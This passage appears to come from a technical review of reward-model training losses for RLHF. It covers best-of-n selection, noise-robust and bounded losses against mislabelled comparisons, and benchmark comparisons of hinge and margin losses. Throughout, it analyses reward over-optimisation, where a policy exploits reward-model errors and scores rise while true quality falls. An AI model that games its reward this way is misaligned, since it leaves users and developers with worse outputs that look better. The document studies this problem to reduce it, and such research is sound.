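where π_ref is the response's probability under the reference policy and F is the probability that a random sample scores lower. The scores affect only F, and F depends only on their order. Any transformation that preserves the order, such as doubling the scores, taking their cube or squeezing them between 0 and 1, leaves the result unchanged.

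In the example above, F is 0.999 for the bad response. Best-of-n returns this response whenever it is among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 - 0.999^n. This is 1% for n = 10, 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000, whether the response leads by 10 points or by 2.

Best-of-n also over-optimised in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the size of the scores cannot be the whole cause. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Taking more samples similarly raises the chance of finding a response that the reward model overrates.

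The decline can come from a very small part of the ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, sort the possible responses to a prompt by score and let Q(u) be the average true quality at position u, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. The expected quality of best-of-n is then

∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n-1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight n × u^(n-1) concentrates near the top. At n = 64, about half of it lies in the top 1% of responses. Gui and colleagues prove that quality can fall as n increases only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring responses are worse on average than lower-scoring ones. A reward model could have excellent average accuracy and still have this fault in the top 1% of responses.

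They also work out when independent errors in the scores would cause it. If the errors are normally distributed, quality keeps rising with n. If they have heavy tails, so that huge errors are not very rare, the top scores eventually reflect only the errors, and quality falls back to that of a random response. The size of errors during training may therefore matter even in best-of-n. But shrinking the scores after training would not help, because the same responses would still rank highest.

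In practice, Gui and colleagues found few such failures. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses to each prompt, and saw failures only in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, with 256 answers to each, no reward model showed a statistically clear decline in correctness when given both the question and the answer. One did when given only the answer, with correctness peaking at n = 4 and falling six percentage points by n = 256. These pools are small compared with the 60,000 samples in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and a fault confined to the top 0.1% of responses has little effect until n approaches 1,000. The results suggest best-of-n is fairly safe at ordinary values of n, but they don't rule out a decline at larger ones.

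In a variant called soft best-of-n, the size of the score differences does affect the choice. It picks one of the n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score), so λ corresponds to 1/β. Khalaf and colleagues recommend it as a hedge against misleadingly high scores. Suppose the bad response appears once among 100 samples and λ is 1. If it scores 2 points above each of the others, soft best-of-n picks it 7% of the time, compared with 100% for ordinary best-of-n. If it scores 10 points above them, soft best-of-n picks it 99.6% of the time and so offers almost no protection.

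### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. They point out that people use neural classifiers for their accuracy even though they are often overconfident, and argue that the same should apply to reward models. If the learned scores are an increasing function of the true rewards, a property they call order consistency, the predicted probabilities may be wrong, but this "won't affect optimization results". The applications they name are sampling-based optimisation, which includes best-of-n, and contextual bandits, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each decision stands alone.

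They also prove that a model which agrees closely enough with noisy labels will usually agree with the true order. They assume that labellers make fewer mistakes when the true difference is larger, which seems reasonable. The model must also agree with more than 85% of the labels, which is a harder condition to meet. InstructGPT's reward models agreed with only about 72%. The theorem therefore does not cover data as noisy as InstructGPT's, although a reward model trained on such data may still learn a good ranking.

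If only the order of responses matters, the Bradley-Terry model is optional. Sun and colleagues instead split each comparison into two separate examples, a winner and a loser, and train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won. The classifier isn't given the pairings. Its predicted log odds of winning serve as the score. This lets developers use any standard classifier, including decision trees, which don't fit easily into the usual paired training.

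If responses face the same mix of opponents, this score ranks them in the same order as the Bradley-Terry score, but the gaps between them differ. Suppose half the opponents have a true reward of 0 and half have 4. Responses with true rewards of 2, 4 and 6 would win 50%, 74% and 94% of their comparisons, which gives scores of 0, 1.05 and 2.74. The true gaps are both 2, but the learned gaps are 1.05 and 1.69. This doesn't affect best-of-n, but it would change the policy that reinforcement learning produces, and no choice of β would fully correct it.

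Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used three language models, each with and without fine-tuning on example answers, and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models served as the gold standard and supplied the labels. The new reward models were small networks or sets of decision trees that took a numerical summary of each prompt and response as input. The researchers used each new model to pick the best of 500 responses and measured the improvement in gold score.

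The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models with anywhere from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and their performance fell less when the researchers made the labels noisier. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Labels with as much disagreement as InstructGPT's would be noisier than that, so the result is relevant to real data. But it doesn't show that more restrained losses are better, because the two approaches differ mainly in whether training uses the responses in pairs.

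The experiments also cannot test whether the size of reward scores matters in reinforcement learning, because best-of-500 selects the same response under any transformation that preserves the scores' order. Sun and colleagues chose best-of-n because it is stable and performs well, and because training a separate policy with PPO for each of 12,000 set-ups would have been impractical. These are sensible reasons, but the broader claim about optimisation remains untested in reinforcement learning, where it is most doubtful.

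An example shows how the claim can fail. Suppose a language model can answer in a cautious style, which always produces a response of quality 2, or a bold style, which produces quality 0 or 3 with equal probability. The cautious style is better on average, by 2 to 1.5. Suppose also that a reward model scores responses of quality 0, 2 and 3 as 0, 2 and 6. This ranking is correct, but it gives the bold style an average score of 3. Reinforcement learning would favour the bold style, raising the average score from 2 to 3 while average quality fell from 2 to 1.5.

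This is over-optimisation even though the reward model ranks the responses correctly. It does not contradict the theorem of Nishimori and colleagues, which concerns a policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately. Such a policy would always write the response of quality 3. A real language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so it may be unable to produce the good bold answers without the bad ones. The harm also depends on the reward model exaggerating some differences more than others. If it had doubled the true values, to 0, 4 and 6, the cautious style would still score higher. A loss could therefore reduce over-optimisation by correcting the relative gaps between scores, even if it left their order unchanged.

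Ranking responses correctly is also not enough when the gaps between their scores are too small. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning can be arbitrarily slow, even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. For best-of-n, however, they show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

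A developer can make reinforcement learning depend only on the order of the scores by changing the objective. Amini and colleagues train a policy to imitate best-of-n, so that users get a similar result from a single sample. A simplified version of their objective replaces each score with (n - 1) × log F, where F is again the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. An extremely high score adds little, because log F is never above zero. At the 99th percentile, log F is about -0.01, so the highest-scoring response is only about 0.01 ahead before multiplying by n - 1.

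One experiment used the full method to train a model to write positive film reviews. Half of the points with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence came from this method, more than from PPO or DPO. However, the same classifier provided the reward and scored the results, so the experiment shows that training on ranks can work well, but not whether it reduces over-optimisation. A bad response that the reward model ranks first would still come first under this objective.

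## Bounded losses tested on mislabelled comparisons

Some of a reward model's ranking errors come from its training data. If a labeller misreads a response or presses the wrong button, the pair enters the dataset with its label reversed. A bounded loss limits how much one such pair can add to the training loss, and researchers have mostly tested bounded losses by deliberately reversing labels.

### A constant chance of error

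The idea is as old as modern RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They assumed that a labeller has a 10% chance of answering at random, however different the clips are. Half of the random answers will be right by luck, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first clip becomes

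0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ).

The predicted probability of the recorded choice never falls below 0.05. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so the loss on one pair is at most -log 0.05, or about 3.0. Under the plain logistic loss, a pair with a margin of -8 has a loss of 8.0. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when the right answer is obvious. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would make a mistake only once in about 3,000 comparisons at a margin of 8.

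The noise floor permits larger margins, and so more confidence, than the logistic loss. Suppose one response is clearly better and 10% of the labels are flipped. The logistic loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20. Under the noise floor, random answers account for half of the wrong labels, so the best margin solves 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ) = 0.9, which gives 2.83. If 5% of the labels or fewer are wrong, random answers can account for all of them, and no finite margin is best.

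Christiano and colleagues (2017) mention that early experiments favoured the noise floor, but none of their six published ablations removes it, so the paper does not show how much it helped. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they do not explain their choice of a 10% rate, and fits the rate to the data instead. Christiano and colleagues also rescaled the scores to a fixed standard deviation before reinforcement learning, so inflating every margin by the same factor would not have affected the policy.

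### Smoothing and debiasing

Label smoothing also assumes that some labels are wrong, but it makes margins smaller. It treats every label as having a probability ε of being wrong, and averages the logistic loss over both possibilities:

(1 - ε) × log(1 + e^(-Δ)) + ε × log(1 + e^Δ).

Since log(1 + e^Δ) equals log(1 + e^(-Δ)) + Δ, this simplifies to

log(1 + e^(-Δ)) + εΔ.

Label smoothing adds a penalty proportional to the margin. With ε at 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20 and rises beyond it, even when every label is correct. The loss is therefore two-sided and unbounded. The direct alignment version is called conservative DPO (cDPO).

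Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss that does the reverse. If labels flip at random with a known probability ε, their debiased loss is

log(1 + e^(-Δ)) - εΔ/(1 - 2ε).

Averaged over the label flips, the debiased loss equals the logistic loss on the correct labels. Its direct alignment version is robust DPO (rDPO). Debiasing encourages a larger margin to offset the effect of the wrong labels, whereas smoothing penalises one.

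| Share of recorded labels favouring the first response | 80% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 | no finite value |
| Noise floor, 10% random answers | 1.61 | 2.83 | no finite value | no finite value |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.52 | 1.82 | 2.20 |

The table gives the best margin in each case. A debiased loss with ε at 0.05 has the same best margins as the noise floor, because 10% random answers produce 5% wrong ones. However, the two losses have very different slopes for confident mistakes. At a margin of -4, the logistic slope is -0.98, which the noise floor weakens to -0.24 and debiasing strengthens slightly to -1.04. Debiasing works only on average, by pushing harder on every label and relying on correct labels to outnumber wrong ones.

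That reliance increases the amount of data needed. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound under which labels with a flip rate of ε require about 1/(1 - 2ε)² times as many comparisons as correct labels. The factor is 1.6 at 10% flips and 25 at 40%. The bound also requires the reference policy's responses to vary in every direction that the model's features can vary. For example, if the reference policy never writes long answers, the model cannot learn how to value length from comparisons between that policy's responses.

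### Losses that preserve the ranking under random flips

Smoothing and debiasing both need a value for ε. Nishimori and colleagues avoid this by using the symmetric losses described earlier, for which ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(-Δ) equals a constant K. K is 1 for the sigmoid and ramp losses and 2 for the unhinged loss.

Suppose a reward model has an average loss of R on correct labels, and random flips then reverse a share ε of them. Each flip changes a pair's loss from ℓ to K - ℓ, so the expected average becomes

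(1 - ε)R + ε(K - R) = (1 - 2ε)R + εK.

With K = 1 and 30% of labels flipped, the average loss is 0.4R + 0.3. A reward model that averages 0.10 on correct labels will average 0.34 with the flips, and a worse model that averages 0.20 will average 0.38. The better of any two reward models will still have the lower loss while fewer than half the labels are flipped. But the gap in this example shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04, so telling the two models apart takes more data.

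The logistic loss does not have this property. Random flips add ε times the average margin to it, exactly as label smoothing does. Take one reward model that ranks every pair correctly with a margin of 4, and another that ranks 90% correctly with a margin of 1 and the rest wrongly with a margin of -1. On correct labels their logistic losses are 0.02 and 0.41. With 30% of labels flipped, the losses are 1.22 and 0.65, so the less accurate model has the lower loss. But if the first model's scores were scaled down until every margin was 0.85, its loss on the flipped labels would be 0.61, again lower than the second model's. The logistic loss therefore still favours correct rankings when a network can adjust the scale of its scores, and random flips mainly make its margins smaller. Under the sigmoid loss, flips do not shrink the margins, because the best margin has no limit whether or not labels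 are flipped.

Nishimori and colleagues extend their result to one-sided errors, giving the example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over those of an older model regardless of quality. They argue that swapping the two responses in a pair also swaps the label, so errors in one direction can be averaged with errors in the other. This works if the order of the responses is random and the errors depend on that order, but not for the annotator in the example, whose errors depend on which model wrote the response.

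Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and the annotator wrongly gives it the win in 16 of the other 40. A reward model that always prefers GPT-4 is wrong about 40 pairs but disagrees with only 24 labels. A second reward model that gets all 40 of the older model's wins right, and half of GPT-4's, is wrong about 30 pairs but disagrees with 46 labels. If all margins are at least 1 in size, the ramp loss counts disagreements, so it is lower for the first reward model, which shares the annotator's bias. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out errors whose probability varies from pair to pair, as when similar responses are more likely to be confused. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss for errors of this kind.

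### What the policy theorem assumes

Symmetric losses do not recover the size of reward differences, so the case for optimising their scores depends on Nishimori and colleagues' theorem that a correctly ordered reward improves the policy. One proof uses the ratio w of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. The gain in average true reward equals the covariance between true reward and w among the reference policy's responses. For the best policy, w is e^(r/β)/Z, which rises with the score r. If the score also rises with true reward, the covariance is positive and the policy improves.

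The argument extends further than Nishimori and colleagues take it. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 gives the same policy as taking the β = 1 policy as a new reference and optimising the same scores again at β = 1. The theorem also applies to this second step, so true quality rises again. Under the theorem's assumptions, over-optimisation therefore cannot happen at any β. This holds for the logistic loss as well as for symmetric losses, because the logistic loss also orders responses correctly with unlimited data. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect either kind of loss to over-optimise less than the other.

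The most important assumption is coverage, which requires every possible pair of responses to have some chance of appearing in the comparisons. No language dataset comes close to meeting this. The policy can write responses unlike any that labellers compared, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most over-optimisation to such responses.

In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, before the agent had learned to play, and then optimised the resulting reward model. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley over and over. A program labelled the comparisons using the game's true reward, so there were no human mistakes whose effect a bounded loss could limit. The reward model had never been trained on comparisons between clips of competent play.

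The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study training for a limited number of steps with a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. In their analysis, performance on new examples declines as noise increases, at a rate that depends on the preference data and the number of samples.

### Digits and chatbots

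Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on images of handwritten digits. The true reward of an image was its digit, and the Bradley-Terry model generated the labels, so a 7 usually but not always beat a 6. They flipped up to 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs, trained a small network on those pairs, and measured how often it scored the larger digit higher. The results are averages over five seeds.

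| Share of labels flipped | Ramp | Sigmoid | Unhinged | Hinge | Logistic | *Correct training labels (estimate)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 77.7% | 89.4% | 89.8% | *91%* |
| 10% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 76.9% | 81.2% | 80.8% | *83%* |
| 20% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% | *75%* |
| 30% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 70.0% | 66.5% | 66.2% | *67%* |
| 40% | 70.8% | 68.8% | 61.6% | 57.6% | 58.3% | *58%* |

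The ramp and sigmoid losses perform best by a wide margin at 30% flips, and the differences are many times the variation between seeds. The last column estimates the share of training labels that were correct, using the Bradley-Terry formula and assuming that all digits are equally common. At every noise level, the logistic network's accuracy on new pairs is within about two percentage points of this share. A network that memorised its labels, including the mistakes, would behave much like this, which may explain why the logistic loss does so badly.

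The network went through the training examples 100 times, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. Developers usually train reward models on language for a single pass to avoid this, so a bounded loss should help them less. The experiment also clipped every score to between -20 and 20. Without clipping, symmetric losses would set no limit on the scores.

In the language experiment, Nishimori and colleagues used direct alignment to fine-tune Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct for one pass on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and separately on 20,000 from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each new response was more helpful than a reference response. On UltraFeedback with 40% of the preference labels flipped, the sigmoid loss won 60.7% of the time, the ramp loss 59.5%, plain DPO 55.5%, rDPO 55.2% and cDPO 54.4%.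 On the Anthropic data, the sigmoid loss won 82.1% of the time and DPO 79.6%, and the ramp loss was level with DPO.

More than half of the sigmoid loss's lead on UltraFeedback existed before any labels were flipped. With the original labels, its win rate was 63.3%, compared with 60.3% for DPO. Those labels may already have contained mistakes, which would favour the bounded loss. But every method used the same learning rate and a β of 0.1, which may suit one loss better than another. The ten seeds in this experiment varied the sampling of responses, so the reported significance tests do not account for differences between training runs.

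The comparison with rDPO is also uncertain. The rDPO formula in Nishimori and colleagues' appendix has a plus sign where Chowdhury and colleagues' formula has a minus. If the code matches the printed formula, the rDPO baseline was label smoothing multiplied by a constant, and results similar to cDPO's would be expected.

Each policy has one β and one win rate per noise level, so the experiment cannot show whether a bounded loss delays over-optimisation. That would require measuring true quality at several distances from the reference policy, as Gao and colleagues did. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) plots reward against KL divergence for DPO on film reviews, but the noise in that test was low-quality text in the initial fine-tuning data, and the test did not alter the comparisons.

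### ROPO and the price of robustness

Another baseline, ROPO (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses, with usual weights of about 0.25 and 3.5 respectively. The logistic part leaves the mixture unbounded, but for confident mistakes the mixture's slope settles near a quarter of the logistic loss's.

Liang and colleagues kept the logistic part because the sigmoid loss alone favours complete certainty, even when the majority is narrow. They thought the logistic loss might protect minority views because it produces less certain predictions.

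Besides changing the loss, the full ROPO method discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, on the assumption that many are mislabelled, and generates new responses to make up for the lost prompts. On one summarisation dataset, Mistral-7B trained with ROPO won 75.8% of comparisons when 40% of the preference labels were flipped, compared with 49.6% for DPO. Much of that gap could come from the filtering and the new data. An ablation on UltraFeedback separates these effects, using GPT-4 to compare the responses with those of an older OpenAI model.

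| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mixed loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Mixed loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Full ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the loss alone accounted for 3.6 points of the improvement, and filtering added 1.8. With the original labels, the loss alone did 1.4 points worse than DPO. That DPO figure came from an earlier published model, so a difference this small may not mean much. Liang and colleagues describe the loss as a consistent improvement and filtering as the most effective component, but neither description fits these figures.

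A loss that discounts surprising labels also discounts those that are correct. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found a larger drop in performance of this kind for two other noise-resistant versions of DPO. On a task that turned commands about health worker priorities into reward functions, plain DPO scored 55.0 with clean labels and the robust versions scored 40.0 and 35.3. With a little noise, plain DPO fell to 45.0, while the robust versions scored 54.8 and 63.9. Whether a robust version does better therefore depends on how many labels are wrong, which a developer rarely knows.

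### Separate reward models

Most of these experiments train the policy directly, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) tests separate reward models on three datasets with flipped labels. One of its baselines, F-correction, adjusts the predicted probability for the flip rate before calculating the loss, as the noise floor does. On UltraFeedback, this raised the share of variation in quality ratings that the reward model explained from 39.5% to 40.9%. A method that separates clean labels from noisy ones reached 45.1%, and also outperformed F-correction on the other two datasets by this measure. The labels came from splitting ratings of single responses into high and low, so the results may not carry over exactly to pairwise comparisons.

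*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also flips comparisons at random and trains a policy with PPO, but it uses a different reward model design, so its results do not isolate the effect of a bounded loss.

Chowdhury and colleagues come closest to testing the whole sequence from flipped labels to reward model to policy. They had GPT-2 Large write film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the gold reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in gold score and flipped 40% of the labels. They then trained a reward model with each loss on up to 10,000 comparisons and ran PPO for one pass. The policy's average gold score was 0.78 with the logistic loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the debiased loss. It was 0.99 with the logistic loss and clean labels.

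These results do not fit the idea that smaller margins are safer. When ε matched the true flip rate, the margin that minimised the loss on a clear pair was 0.41 for the logistic loss and 0.08 for smoothing, while the debiased loss set no limit. Smoothing and the debiased loss both beat the logistic loss, and the debiased loss did best. Smoothing lost its advantage over the logistic loss in direct alignment, where the gold scores after 1,000 steps were 0.83 for cDPO (smoothed), 0.88 for DPO (logistic) and 0.99 for rDPO (debiased).

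Chowdhury and colleagues report the gold score for PPO only at the end of training. The logistic policy's final score of 0.78 could therefore mean that its reward model was a poor guide from the start, or that the policy reached a higher score earlier and then over-optimised.

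## Hinge and margin losses compared on reward-model benchmarks

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a policy against every reward model they compared. This takes a lot of compute, and most comparisons of losses leave it out. Researchers instead train one reward model with each loss and count how often it gives the higher score to the response that the labeller preferred. Meta, NVIDIA and Skywork AI have published such comparisons, using large language models and labels that nobody had deliberately flipped.

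### The margin term in Llama 2

Meta's labellers chose the better of two responses and also graded how much better it was. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, built these grades into the reward model's loss by subtracting a margin term m from the margin:

log(1 + e^(-(Δ - m))).

They tried a small and a large set of values for m, and measured accuracy on held-out comparisons of helpfulness.

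| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m, small version* | *1* | *2/3* | *1/3* | *0* | |
| *m, large version* | *3* | *2* | *1* | *0* | |
| Accuracy without the term | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy with small m | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy with large m | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

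The large-margin version gained 1.6 points of accuracy on the clearest pairs and lost 0.2 on the closest ones. Average accuracy rose by half a point at most. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving the policy, which would make the gain on those pairs worth the small loss on close ones.

The term pushes scores further apart rather than restraining their separation, and because m is never negative, it does not push any pair towards a smaller margin. When m is 3, a pair must reach a margin of 4 before its loss falls as low as the plain logistic loss at a margin of 1. At 4, the slope is still -0.27, about 15 times as steep as without the term. If nine labellers in ten mark a response "significantly better" and the tenth finds the other one slightly better, the average loss is lowest at a margin of about 5.1, compared with 2.20 for the plain loss.

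Touvron and colleagues also plotted the scores on the test set. With the margin term, the scores became more extreme and split into a high group and a low group, and the larger term made the split more pronounced. They warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution and recommended more work on calibration. Advocates of restrained losses worry about the same problem, but the ablation compares only reward models, so it doesn't show whether the split made any policy worse.

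Meta later dropped the margin term because its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024). The paper does not give the extreme scores as a reason. Merging the top two grades and discarding the others may also have contributed, because a term that depends on the grade is the same for every pair when only one grade is left. Lambert notes that training on the strength of preferences has not become standard practice.

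The same grades can also limit margins. When Liu, Pan and colleagues convert them into probabilities, the best margin for "slightly better" is 1.10. Meta's large margin term instead raises the best margin for that grade by one point over the plain loss, and if all annotators agree, there is no finite best margin.

### Ratings against comparisons

A developer can avoid comparisons by asking labellers to rate each response separately and training the reward model to predict the rating. The usual loss for this regression is (score - rating)². Unlike the squared loss on margins, it acts on each score alone. If ratings run from 0 to 4, a network that fits them well cannot score two training responses more than 4 points apart.

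Earlier comparisons between regression and the logistic loss used different data for each, so nobody could separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) solved this by collecting both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses. Three to five annotators rated each response and then marked which of the two was better, on a scale from slightly better (1) to much better (3). The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair. They removed pairs on which even those three disagreed widely or whose average rounded to zero, which left 6,766 training pairs.

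The comparison is fair in its prompts and responses, but the logistic models were trained without the near ties. In experiments by Liu, Pan and colleagues, including a moderate share of tied pairs helped reward models learn. Regression does not need to remove such pairs, since two responses can have the same rating.

Wang and colleagues tested the plain logistic loss, Meta's margin term with m equal to the marked strength, and a new "scaled" loss that uses the strength as a weight instead:

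m × log(1 + e^(-Δ)).

Training on a pair with m = 3 is like including it three times. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin wider for a pair marked "much better", measured as the slope with its sign reversed.

| Loss | Δ = -3 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| With margin term, m = 3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Scaled, m = 3 | 2.86 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

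The scaled loss has almost three times the gradient of the margin term on a serious mistake, but its gradient shrinks much sooner once the ranking is right. It still permits larger margins than the plain loss when dissenting votes are mild. In the earlier example, with nine strong votes against one slight vote, its best margin is 3.30, compared with 2.20 for the plain loss and 5.1 for the margin term.

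Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation for the weakness of the margin term. With m = 3, a correct prediction with a margin of 1 still has a loss of 2.13, and they suggest that such a high loss could lead the model away from correct predictions. But reducing this loss widens the correct margin, so any harm would have to come indirectly, through changes to weights that other pairs also depend on.

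Each version was trained from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tested on RewardBench, which has 2,985 comparisons in four categories. The overall score is the average of the four category accuracies. Each logistic version was also trained starting from the finished regression model.

| Loss | Starting from Llama 3.1 | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | |
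| Logistic | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With margin term | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

In fresh training runs, the margin term did not change the overall score. The scaled loss raised it by 1.2 points, to within 0.3 points of regression. When training continued from the regression model, only the scaled loss improved on it.

These gaps are less reliable than they look. For each experiment, Wang and colleagues chose the best of three learning rates and, from four saved checkpoints, reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. This favours lucky runs, because RewardBench is also the test. Changes to the data also mattered as much as the choice of loss. Leaving in the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the score of their best unmodified reward model by a full point.

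The regression result is more relevant to restraint because it suggests that keeping scores in a narrow range does not reduce accuracy, at least when human ratings are available. The regression model was about as accurate as the best logistic model trained from the same starting point, though its scores mostly stayed within the 0 to 4 range of the ratings. The logistic model's scores ran from -33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, partly because a final step exaggerated the changes made in training. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison on the same two datasets with many other base models and found that regression clearly did better.

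Wang and colleagues also trained policies, but their main reinforcement learning results all use one reward model, the scaled one with the exaggerated final step. They compared policies trained with the three logistic losses only in direct alignment, where the results were almost identical. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, the plain, margin and scaled versions won 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% of comparisons with an older GPT-4 model, each with an uncertainty of nearly three points.

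Their use of PPO also shows how published results can hide over-optimisation. They saved checkpoints often because PPO was unstable, and kept the policy from step 26 of the 57 steps in the first round. Picking the best checkpoint is sensible, but if quality had peaked and then declined because the policy was exploiting the reward model, the final table would not show it.

### Eight losses on 80,000 pairs

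*Skywork-Reward*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), has the broadest comparison of losses. They trained Gemma-2-27B, a Google language model, on about 80,000 preference pairs with each of eight losses, and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. In the formulas below, r_w is the score of the preferred response and r_l the score of the rejected one.

| Loss | Formula | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
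|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | -log σ(Δ) | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Temperature-adjusted | -log σ(Δ/T) | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | -(1 - σ(Δ))^γ × log σ(Δ) | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | -(1 - 2 max(σ(Δ) - 0.5, 0))^γ × log σ(Δ) | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | max(0, m - Δ) | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | (1 - σ(Δ)^(1-t))/(1 - t), with t negative | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
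| Margin squared | (Δ - m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | -log σ(r_w) - log(1 - σ(r_l)) | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The temperature-adjusted loss gives a rough idea of how much these numbers vary for reasons unrelated to the best ranking. It divides the margin by T, so if T is 2, scores twice as large give exactly the same loss. A network that can rescale its output therefore has the same best ranking under both losses. Any difference between the two models must come from the course of training, since T also changes how fast the weights move. The models still differ by 1.5 points on Chat and 0.7 on Safety, so differences of that size between the other losses are weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

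The averages are even closer, with the top five losses within half a point of each other. A gap of 0.1 points is about three of the 2,985 comparisons, ignoring the different sizes of the categories. Liu, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the logistic loss is the best overall. A more cautious reading is that this loss did at least as well as the others, and that replacing it with the hinge loss made little difference.

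**Focal loss** originated in image recognition, where most examples are easy and can outweigh the hard ones. It multiplies the logistic loss by (1 - σ(Δ))^γ, which is small when the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. When γ is 2, the loss at a margin of 4 is about 3,000 times smaller than the plain logistic loss, while at -4 it is only 4% smaller. The version with a penalty gives full weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly or ties, and reduces the weight only for pairs it ranks correctly.

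Focal loss also produces smaller margins when labellers disagree. With 90% agreement and γ at 2, the average focal loss is lowest at a margin of 0.82, compared with 2.20 for the logistic loss. When all labellers agree, widening the margin always lowers the focal loss, but the reduction shrinks very quickly. Focal loss therefore mildly restrains margins, and on this benchmark it was only 0.2 points less accurate than the logistic loss.

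The **tempered logarithm** is the only bounded loss of the eight. Its maximum is 1/(1 - t), which is less than 1 for any negative t, and setting t to zero would give the sigmoid loss. With t at -1, its slope at a margin of -4 is about 3,000 times weaker than the logistic slope, so a pair the model gets badly wrong has almost no effect on training. This may explain the drop of four points on Chat Hard, where the test pairs include deliberately misleading responses, because a model has to correct confident mistakes to learn to recognise them. The curated training labels also probably contained fewer errors than the deliberately flipped ones in the experiments above, so ignoring surprising labels had less benefit.

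The pointwise loss trains the model to score every preferred response above zero and every rejected response below zero, without using the margin between them. Suppose a strong language model writes two answers to a question, with true qualities of 4 and 3, and a weak one writes two answers to a similar question, with true qualities of 2 and 1. Scores equal to these qualities rank both pairs correctly and satisfy any loss that requires only a margin of 1. The pointwise loss pushes the answer of quality 3 below zero because it was rejected and the answer of quality 2 above zero because it was preferred, which reverses the order of those two answers.

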